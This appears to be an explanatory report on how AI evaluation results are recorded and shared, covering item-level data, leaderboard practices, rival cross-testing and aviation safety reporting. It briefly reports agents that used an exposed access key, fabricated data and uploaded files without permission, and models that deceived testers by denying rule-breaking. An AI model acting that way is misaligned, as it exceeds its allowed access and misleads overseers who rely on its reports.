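| Source | Who produced the result, whether they are the model's developer, and whether the score comes from a test run or from a published document |
| Model | Which model it was, and which online service or local software ran it |
| Settings | For example the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, its possible range and whether a lower number is better |
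| Item-level data (optional) | Each question, answer and score, in a separate linked file |

The results block prevents mix-ups between metrics with similar names by recording which version of a metric was used. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. Researchers calculate it as e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text, counted either in words or in *tokens* (the word fragments that a model processes). For the model Llama 2 7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

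Item-level files can reveal problems that average scores don't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with HELM's published records. In one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the rerun and the published records each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. An update to pandas, a data-handling library, had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the same random seed picked different products. Anyone matching answers by ID number would have compared replies to different questions. The converter had also given each question a code derived from its text and correct answer, and none of those codes matched.

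With answers from many models, researchers can also estimate how hard each question is. The simplest method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Batzner and colleagues fitted this relationship to item-level data from three benchmarks in the repository. They found that the word puzzles of Wordle Arena were generally harder, and more varied in difficulty, than the graduate-level questions of GPQA, a difference that the two benchmarks' average scores could not have shown.

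### Following one score

One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* comes from Arcadia Impact, which tested xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. Arcadia Impact ran the test with Inspect AI, and the project has a converter for Inspect AI logs. The converter copies the start time, model name, settings and scores from the log into the matching fields.

In this record, the source block lists Arcadia Impact as a third party that ran the test itself. The results block gives an accuracy of 0.0385 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one correct answer in every 26. The record's identifier includes a time in April 2025, but the record dates from April 2026, so the result probably reached the repository about a year after the test.

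A contributor can check a converted file on their own computer and then upload it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a maintainer has to approve. An automatic validator checks for missing required fields, values of the wrong type and likely duplicates. Each accepted file has a random identifier as its name, so a second test of Grok 2 on GAIA would get its own record instead of overwriting the first.

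Nobody can rewrite an accepted record, because other researchers may already have used it. To fix an error, a contributor adds a new record, which is then linked from the old one. If the data were faulty from the start, the maintainers mark the record as retracted but keep it. When two valid tests give different scores, the repository keeps both. For example, it has both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, each with the name of its harness.

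If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with outdated software, the maintainers would, under the project's rules, keep the score, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. The maintainers try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority, recording any dissent. Batzner and colleagues say that nobody has yet disputed a record, so the rules haven't been tested by a company that wants an embarrassing score removed.

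### Joining before the others

Every Eval Ever avoids most of the first-mover disadvantage because a developer can keep using its harness and favourite leaderboards and submit a copy of the results. Besides the converters for the three harnesses, contributors have written about fifteen for leaderboards and other public sources. A company with an in-house harness would still have to write its own converter.

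A contributor can also leave most fields blank, so repositories can accept old results whose settings nobody wrote down, and a cautious developer can publish a score without the details that worry its lawyers. A stricter standard would produce better records but exclude most existing results.

Third parties can enter published scores without asking the developer, which is the most important feature for reaching critical mass. The repository therefore already had many results before any large company joined, and a newcomer can immediately compare its model with thousands of others.

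Third-party entries also give a developer less reason to submit anything. If volunteers have already copied its headline scores, its model appears in the repository's comparisons without any work by the company. But volunteers can't copy the settings and individual answers that the company never published.

Sharing a typical result saves little money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the repository would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the models. Their middle estimate of $221,000 assumes 1,000 short questions per test and a second model that grades the answers. That works out to 96 cents for each of the 230,000 results, which is less than it would cost to pay an engineer to fill in a record by hand. The case for sharing is stronger for agent tests. The CORE-Agent run of Opus 4.1 cost $412, about 430 times that average.

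### What the repository holds

By 4 May 2026, the repository had more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is probably too high. The 25 most frequently tested models include "Human", and they list "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as separate models, along with two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

About 71 percent of the results came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and another 12 percent through Hugging Face. Contributors mostly collected scores that were already public and usually came with little explanation. For example, the *inference platform*, the online service that ran the model, is missing or marked as unknown in more than 98 percent of rows. This matters because the same model can give different answers on different services.

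Batzner and colleagues also report that the platform is present in 27 percent of rows on average. Both figures are correct because they are different kinds of average. Suppose one format has 900 rows, none of which include the platform, and another has 100 rows, all of which do. A *micro-average* counts every row equally, giving 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent. A *macro-average* takes the share within each format and averages those shares, giving (0 + 100) / 2, or 50 percent. In the real repository, rows taken from papers are so numerous that they pull the micro-average down to about 1 percent. The macro-average is higher, at 27 percent, because it gives each of the 31 formats equal weight.

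A share of rows is easily confused with an average across formats. In its article, IBM Research says model providers name the platform 2 percent of the time, which is a share of rows, and the temperature less than 25 percent of the time, which is an average across formats. This makes providers seem far more open about temperature. Averaged across formats, the figures are close, at 27 percent for the platform and 23 percent for temperature. Neither average measures how open the providers are, since other people compiled most of the rows.

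The collection also reflects which systems people prefer to test. Excluding human test-takers, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, and most of the models are American.

### Evaluation Cards

Few people will read raw records, so the coalition built Evaluation Cards, a website that combines the records with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. To decide what to display, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) screened 748 papers, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations on how to run and report tests. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (the abstract gives the number as 10).

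The site traces each score through five levels. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 from MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, to results published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced problems, and the metric, accuracy. For each score, the site also shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether readers can fairly compare it with others.

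Reuel and colleagues examined 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (slightly more in the body of the paper). In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. This was not a demanding standard, since for ordinary tests they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

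Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 groups. A sample of 181 groups is too small to conclude much about the other scores, and people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the published result. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test of 26 questions, like the one Grok 2 seems to have taken, getting two more questions right raises the score by 7.7 percentage points.

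The developers' own scores had the poorest documentation. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6 percent of the settings needed to rerun the test, compared with 0.0 percent for the developers' records. Reuel and colleagues think such gaps lie in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. But the zero could also be the result of contributors copying the developers' scores from summary tables and missing settings given elsewhere in the same reports. To find out, someone would need to check the developers' reports for those 180 combinations.

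The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* guide gives the example of a model's page showing that 14 of its 39 scores have enough detail for someone to rerun the test. The site does not give grades or set a pass mark, but a developer might disclose more if a rival's page were more complete, provided customers or regulators paid attention to the number.

### Scores on the model's own page

Hugging Face launched a related system, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the owner of a benchmark dataset can register it, and the dataset's page then collects scores from across the site into a leaderboard. The registration file uses a format based on Inspect AI's to describe how to run the test. Each score is stored alongside the model in a small file that is required to contain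 only the benchmark, the task and the score.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that lets contributors send the same result to both systems. The converter checks whether the model's page already has that score or a conflicting one, then prepares the small file with a link back to the full record. A person has to approve the files before the converter submits them. It handles only four benchmarks so far, and GAIA is not among them, so contributors cannot use it to cross-post the Grok 2 score.

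The two systems give developers different amounts of control. Anyone can propose a score for any model on Hugging Face, but the model's owner can reject the proposal or hide the result. In Every Eval Ever, the owner can only dispute a score. A developer that fears embarrassment will prefer Hugging Face's rule, but the rule also makes readers less sure that a model's page lists all its scores. Hugging Face also shows scores only for models that have a page there, which excludes most of the closed models that the leading companies sell.

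The systems also use the word "verified" differently. In Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, it means the test ran on the company's computing service with Inspect AI. On Evaluation Cards, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means the organisation sent the result from its own account, so a developer could get the checkmark for a score that nobody else has checked.

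### Who submits and who pays

None of the *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models, appears to submit its results regularly. The repository's list of source organisations in May 2026 included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. It listed Google DeepMind as the source of 108 results, or 0.05 percent of the total, but someone else may have copied those from a DeepMind page. Some records are labelled "first party", but the label identifies who ran the test, and anyone could have submitted the record. In its guide to the checkmark, the coalition is still "calling on all model developers" to take part.

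The companies are not hostile to the project. Researchers at IBM and Hugging Face help lead it, and one *Every Eval Ever* co-author works at Meta's research laboratory FAIR. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google help fund the research of one *Evaluation Cards* co-author. Supporting an academic costs these companies little and reveals nothing about their models, but publishing a log of individual answers may reveal a good deal.

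Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, and the EvalEval Coalition maintains theirs. The coalition reports more than 500 members in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, and Hugging Face also stores the repository. The acknowledgements in *Evaluation Cards* list fellowships and research grants to individual authors, but no separate budget for running the service.

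Contributors who do substantial work on a release can become co-authors of its paper. This is a sensible reward for a doctoral student but of little use to a product manager at an AI company. It also gives people more reason to build a converter than to repair it two years later, when a leaderboard's layout has changed and there is no new paper to write.

The Dutch universities in Lee's study feared that a company might buy an open project they relied on. A takeover of a benchmark score repository would do less damage, because anyone can download the records and host them elsewhere, though the new host would have to find its own maintainers.

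### The risk of a thirty-second format

A common format could easily become one more format to support. *Evaluation Cards* compares itself with 15 earlier schemes for documenting models, datasets or tests, many of which never got beyond a proposal. Every Eval Ever and Community Evals appeared in the same month, with different file formats and partly overlapping purposes. Reuel and colleagues admit that another standard "in isolation" does not solve a coordination problem, and argue for infrastructure that connects the existing standards.

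Programmers would need 930 converters (31 × 30) to translate each of 31 formats directly into every other, but only 31 to bring all the results together in a common format. Each new format then needs only one more converter, and nobody has to persuade the owners of the other formats to change anything.

If the project failed, it would leave an ageing archive and some wasted volunteer work, and most testers would carry on as before. That makes it fairly safe to try, but testers can also ignore it without losing anything. In a small sign of outside interest, contributors to Drupal, a free system for building websites, have proposed using the Every Eval Ever schema for the results of their own AI tests.

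The format would be much more secure if the harnesses saved results in it directly. EleutherAI, which created lm-eval-harness, is already one of the coalition's hosts, and Batzner and colleagues want harness developers to offer the format as a standard export. The harness already has the temperature and length limit when it runs a test. If it added them to the shared record automatically, a developer would have to deliberately remove them to keep them out.

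## What developers publish of their own test results

When a developer tests its own model before release, only the developer has the test log. Outsiders learn what the developer chooses to tell them, mostly in a *system card*, a report it publishes alongside a new model.

A system card usually gives average scores on well-known benchmarks, describes the safety tests and explains which safeguards the company thinks the model needs. It may add a few sample conversations. It rarely includes the model's answer to each test question, and the test settings can be hard to find, as Reuel and colleagues reported.

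Developers also describe individual failures. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model achieves the desired outcome by a method its developers did not intend. In one case, according to Mint, an agent used an exposed access key to look for historical data during training, and made the data up when the search failed. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. Such examples are useful warnings, but outsiders would also need to know how many runs the company examined, and what happened in the rest, to judge how common the behaviour is.

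### The case for releasing every answer

The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should release item-level data and the test conditions alongside their average scores whenever law and ethics allow. Every test run already produces this information, but testers routinely discard it after calculating the average.

To show that the idea is practical, the researchers built an archive called OpenEval. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, an average of about 67 responses per question. Item-level data are optional in Every Eval Ever, whereas OpenEval organises all its data by question. It also stores each question's original wording separately from the text the model received, which may include extra instructions or worked examples. Contributing through the OpenEval website is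 much like contributing to Every Eval Ever.

The researchers used the archive to look for faulty questions. They measured each question's *discrimination*, the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on all the others. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the rest of a test. Only the two strongest models answer question A correctly, and only the two weakest answer question B correctly. The questions look equally difficult because half the models get each one right, but A has a discrimination of 0.89 and B has −0.89. Something is probably wrong with B, such as ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key.

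The paper highlights three of the 567 MMLU questions that 66 models answered. One has a discrimination of 0.84, and the other two have values near or below zero. The paper also examines 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed version of the benchmark. Some of these still discriminated poorly, but a smaller share than in MMLU, as the designers had hoped. Many had also become very easy for the 72 newer models in the sample. The two benchmarks were tested on different models, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

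A stranger result came from bAbI Task 15, an old test of simple deduction. In one question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by the pattern of models' scores on them, and the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the test measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should make no difference. Some models may tend to pick "wolf" because wolves are frightening, in which case the average score counts those picks as correct reasoning.

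These methods come from exams for people, who mostly answer independently of one another. AI models often share training data, so they may also share mistakes. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer's models each time, and the results barely changed. This shows that no single developer's models drove the results, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that the models are independent.

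OpenEval also tells us little about whether developers would take part. Much of its data comes from existing public collections such as HELM, and the researchers gathered more themselves. They could find faults in public benchmarks this way without the companies' help, but not in a safety test whose questions and answers exist only on a developer's servers.

### Reasons for holding results back

Developers worry about *contamination*, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. There is good evidence that training on similar questions can also have this effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same type. The model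 won 23.5 percent of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture, but its gains on other tasks were limited.

But contamination is a reason to protect only secret questions, and many benchmarks are public. MMLU has been online for years, so a developer reveals very little by publishing a new model's answers to it. For secret tests, the position paper suggests withholding some of the questions, sharing the data only with registered researchers, or publishing after a delay. It says that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards would work.

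Published answers might also help rivals with *distillation*, training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, calls it a "quiet obstacle" to letting competitors test a model. A list of multiple-choice answers is almost useless for training, and a rival can already buy answers from any model on sale. A long transcript of an agent solving a difficult problem would be more useful, especially if it included reasoning that the company normally hides. Concern about distillation is understandable, but it doesn't explain why companies withhold ordinary benchmark results.

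Some safety tests check whether a model will help make a weapon, or whether testers can get around its safeguards. If a company published the successful attempts, anyone could copy them. Even *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that criticises companies for withholding safety work, accepts this as a reason not to publish. But it applies to a limited set of tests, and a company could often publish the scores and settings while keeping the dangerous answers private.

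Publishing also takes work. The essay's author, a participant in the MATS research programme, asked current and former employees of AI companies about their experience. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of publishing against the effort. The position paper argues that the company only has to convert, check and upload the results, since the model has already answered the questions. The work required is probably a good explanation for why a small team doesn't publish its results, but a poor one for a company that releases several models a year and could automate the conversion.

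Companies also appear to avoid unflattering comparisons, though much of the evidence concerns research papers. The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

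Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had faced resistance to publishing research that drew attention to catastrophic risks. Leo Gao, who worked there at the time, said OpenAI published most of its research on such risks, but that his experience might not be typical. The essay relies on a small number of people and describes parts of its argument as speculative.

### Why silence should give a developer away

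In theory, a bad result should be hard to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in work published in 1981. A seller with a good product has good reason to prove it, so buyers will suspect the sellers who don't.

Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer can prove its model's quality by publishing test results. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, they pay 50 for every model, so any developer whose model is above 50 gains by publishing. Only developers below 50 then stay silent, so buyers pay 25 for their models. Developers above 25 now gain by publishing too. The price of an unproven model falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and eventually almost every developer has published.

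If publishing costs 10, the process stops earlier. Developers above 60 publish first, which lowers the price of silent models to 30. Developers above 40 follow, then those above 30, and so on. Call the final threshold t. The silent developers have an average quality of t/2, so that is what buyers pay them. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

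A developer with a quality of 30 gets 20 after paying 10 to publish, compared with 10 if it stays silent. A developer with a quality of 15 would get only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 10. Overall, 80 percent of developers publish. The quality above which developers publish is always twice the cost of publishing, so nobody publishes if it costs 50 or more.

A good developer gains by publishing first in this market. If its quality is 90 and everyone else is silent, it gets 80 after costs instead of 50. But its success pushes others to publish too, until everyone above 20 has done so. Buyers still pay 50 per model on average, but most developers have spent 10 on publishing, so developers get 42 on average. As a group, they would do better if they could all agree to publish nothing, because each would then get 50.

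The argument fails if buyers can't compare the scores. LLaMA 65B scored about 64 or 49 on MMLU depending on the evaluation harness, so a buyer who sees a 60 from one company and a 55 from another can't tell which model is better. In the extreme case, buyers ignore all published scores and pay 50 for every model. Publishing then costs 10 and doesn't raise the price, so even the best developer doesn't publish. A common format that made scores comparable would put more pressure on companies that don't publish, including those that never adopt the format.

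Buyers also need to know that a developer has run the test. Suppose publishing is free, but only half the developers have tested their models, and buyers don't know which half. A silent developer might be hiding a bad result or might have no result. The silent group then consists of the untested developers, with an average quality of 50, and the tested developers below the threshold, with an average of t/2. Buyers pay the average for the whole group, and at the threshold this price equals t:

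t = (50 + (t/100) × (t/2)) / (1 + t/100)

The solution is about 41, so roughly 41 percent of the developers that ran the test hide the result, even though publishing it would cost them nothing. If a rule made companies list the tests they had run, without the scores, these developers could no longer pass as ones that had not run the test.

A developer can mislead buyers without hiding the test, too. It can take the test many times and publish only the best score.

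### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry method, which uses the gap between two models' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. On the scale commonly used for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

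Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity, to find versions that companies were testing under aliases. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Including the site's leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

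A company could see the private scores before deciding which version to release. Votes involve some luck, so the highest score among several versions will on average be too high, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

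Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and explain that they began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed voters one of Cohere's models. Their interest in the result is a reason for caution, but readers can check the statistical argument themselves.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. A rough calculation suggests that, through luck alone, the best of 27 equally good versions would score on average about 22 points above its true rating. This assumes a standard error of about 11 points, based on the identical copies' margins of error of about 21 points, if these are 95 percent intervals. Versions that differ in quality offer a bigger gain, but part of it is real,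 because the company can also release a model that voters like better.

Arena replied that the two ratings for the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. A better defence would be that votes cast after the release gradually correct a rating that started too high by chance, provided the site counts enough of them.

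The site's operators also denied favouring large companies. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said their testing policy had been public since March 2024. They argued that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large laboratories naturally submitted more. The Decoder reported that they defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version people prefer.

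Companies receive data as well as scores from these tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Private versions increase a company's share because each one collects more questions from visitors. Given the ArenaHard experiment, those questions could help the company raise its next score.

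The researchers recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena says it publishes a score for any tested model that its developer later releases, so a company can't hide a poor score for a model it sells. Voters and buyers still can't see how many other versions the company tried.

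Other changes followed a separate dispute over Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta entered a version it had customised to appeal to voters, which was not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to update their rules. They have since kept a public log of changes to the ranking method. Under the April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it released, and the site can remove the model if the two differ.

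That should stop a company from testing one model and selling another. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions and receive the results in private. The practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. If the site listed the number of versions behind each score, readers could at least allow for the luck that comes with testing several, without companies having to reveal their unreleased models.

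### Letting a rival run the tests

A developer has less control over the results when a competitor runs the tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models to find problems their own tests had missed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they checked whether the models made up facts or showed *misalignment*, meaning behaviour their developers did not want. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse.

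In the joint tests, Mint reported, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, so neither had to face criticism alone. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, considered such cooperation increasingly important as AI entered a "consequential" stage.

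A year later, the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported this in September 2026. A summary in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* says that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, under which each would get access to the other's commercial models through an *API*, the connection that lets outside software use a model. The agreement would exclude unreleased models, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data.

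News reports disagreed about the outcome. Mint described the negotiations as continuing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. On 24 September, Ehsan wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". His account is second-hand, based on a summary by the podcast The AI Daily Brief. But the deal probably did fall through, since The Information reported in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and the talks had taken place months earlier.

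Ehsan suggests several reasons such an agreement might fail. A rival would learn where the model's safeguards break, and it could use the model's answers for distillation. A company that received a warning from a rival and released its model anyway would also have created evidence against itself. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Lawyers would also have had to consider competition law.

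The reported terms dealt with some of these risks. The agreement covered only models already on sale, which a competitor could study as a paying customer, and the ban on keeping data should have made distillation harder. Neither term would have protected a company that was warned of a dangerous flaw in its model. The company might have had to withdraw or repair a product that was earning money, and if it kept selling the model, a plaintiff could ask why it had done so despite the warning.

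OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models voluntarily once, so Ehsan goes too far in concluding that testing between rivals "almost certainly cannot stay voluntary" because a company that takes part creates a record that its competitors avoid. But a single round of tests is easier to accept than a binding agreement, which could keep producing warnings after the companies' interests had changed. The two companies had not given up on working together. A week before the report about the deal, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) said OpenAI was working on safety measures with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

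## Safety data among rivals in aviation and driverless cars

US airlines compete for passengers, yet they pool records of their flights, and their pilots can read about near misses at other airlines. Companies developing driverless cars rarely tell outsiders more about their crashes than the law requires. Companies in both industries would be safer if they learned from one another's mistakes, but all have reason to worry that a written record of their own mistakes could harm them. The airlines found a way to share, although their regulator's first attempt failed completely.

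### A near miss six weeks earlier

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood one another. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, according to NASA (2021), but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

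Accounts differ on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, knew about United's incident. A timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that United shared information about the incident only within the company, while NASA (2016) says the FAA had the information at the time. A former director of the reporting system that grew out of the crash told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, United had already disclosed the hazard, but nobody had the job of reading such reports and warning everyone else.

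The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA, it had received no reports six months later. Pilots had reason to keep quiet, because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself and suggested NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, fought within the government for strong protection for people who reported. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* dates the agreement between the two agencies to August 1975, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

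### How a report becomes a warning

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but nothing else goes wrong. She can describe what happened on the ASRS website or on a paper form, as can air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews. NASA then handles the report as follows:

1. Staff stamp it with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
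2. If it describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. They combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to analyse fully. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask for details.
4. They remove everything that could identify her. The top strip of the form, which has her name and the date stamp, goes back to her, and NASA keeps no copy.
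5. After a final check, they add the report to a public database and destroy the original.

The pilot should keep the strip, because the FAA may learn of her mistake another way, such as from radar. It can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The mistake must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found another violation by her in the previous five years. She must have sent her report within ten days, and the strip proves that she did.

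A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself against her. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the accidents, and sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

The FAA gives up fairly little by offering the waiver, though it may let some people escape penalties they deserve. The agency can still punish deliberate violations, and a pilot who has used the waiver after a finding against her can't use it again for five years. In return, the FAA learns about honest mistakes that it might otherwise never discover.

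ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million, and its staff had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Fewer than a fifth of the reports reach the public database. NASA also emails a monthly newsletter of report extracts and lessons from them to more than 33,000 subscribers.

One alert in 2023 concerned a radio beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while waiting for clearance to continue. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed aircraft circling in different directions, so a crew could have followed its chart correctly and turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it expected to correct the charts by 5 October. Los Angeles airport responded to another alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that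 pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. An inspection for violations would not have caught this problem, because the area already met the official standards.

The number of ASRS reports is a poor measure of danger, because people choose whether to report. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because there were fewer flights during the pandemic. ASRS is useful mainly for finding hazards that nobody had thought to track.

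### Pooling the airlines' flight records

A pilot can send a report to ASRS without her airline's consent. The airline holds digital records of how its aircraft flew, which could show, for example, how often its crews come in to land too fast. Twenty US airlines were routinely analysing such records when the Flight Safety Foundation described their programmes, but until 2008 none had a robust way to compare its results with the rest of the industry's.

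In October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) with seven airlines. MITRE, which runs a federally funded research centre, held the data as a "trusted third party". FAA (2020) reports that airlines were unwilling to share sensitive data until the partners had agreed on how to protect it and remove identifying details. The rules make sharing voluntary, forbid using the data to punish members, and limit analysts to studying safety problems that affect the wider system. A board of FAA and industry representatives approves each study.

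At first, each airline kept its records on a private server, and analysts ran the same query across all the servers and collected only combined results. According to ASIAS, members did not agree until 2015 to let analysts link different kinds of data about the same flight, such as its radar track, its digital record and its crew's safety report. MITRE removes details such as the aircraft's tail number, so analysts can study what happened without learning whose flight it was.

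Each airline can compare itself with an anonymous average, which gives it a reason to join. But an average hides little in a small group. If there are only two airlines and they contribute equally, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. With seven, an airline can work out only the average of the other six. Anonymity therefore also requires a minimum number of members, which the founders reached by having seven airlines sign at the start.

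The ASIAS pool held fewer than one million flight records in 2007 and more than 31 million by 2020, when all the major US airlines belonged. More than 220 operators have now joined. The FAA requires airlines with flight-data programmes to give it summary results, but its rules only encourage them to share data with ASIAS.

At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways sometimes came close enough to set off collision warnings. ASIAS supplied analysis to a team studying the risk, and in 2022, after a decade of work on the problem, the airport adopted a new approach to one runway, angled three degrees away from the other runway. Data from one airline would have covered only some of the arriving aircraft, and no airline could have redesigned the approach by itself.

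It is harder to say how many accidents the pool has prevented. After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a White House commission called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. A joint government and industry safety team reported an 83 percent reduction by autumn 2007. ASIAS began only that autumn, so it could not have caused the reduction. The safety team has since used ASIAS data to introduce precautions before an accident drew attention to the risk, but nobody can know how many crashes would have happened without them.

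ASIAS is also not open infrastructure, because outsiders cannot search its flight records as they can the ASRS database. Members would probably not have contributed the records if outsiders could search them. ASIAS resembles the members-only repository in the earlier free-riding example.

### What driverless-car companies keep to themselves

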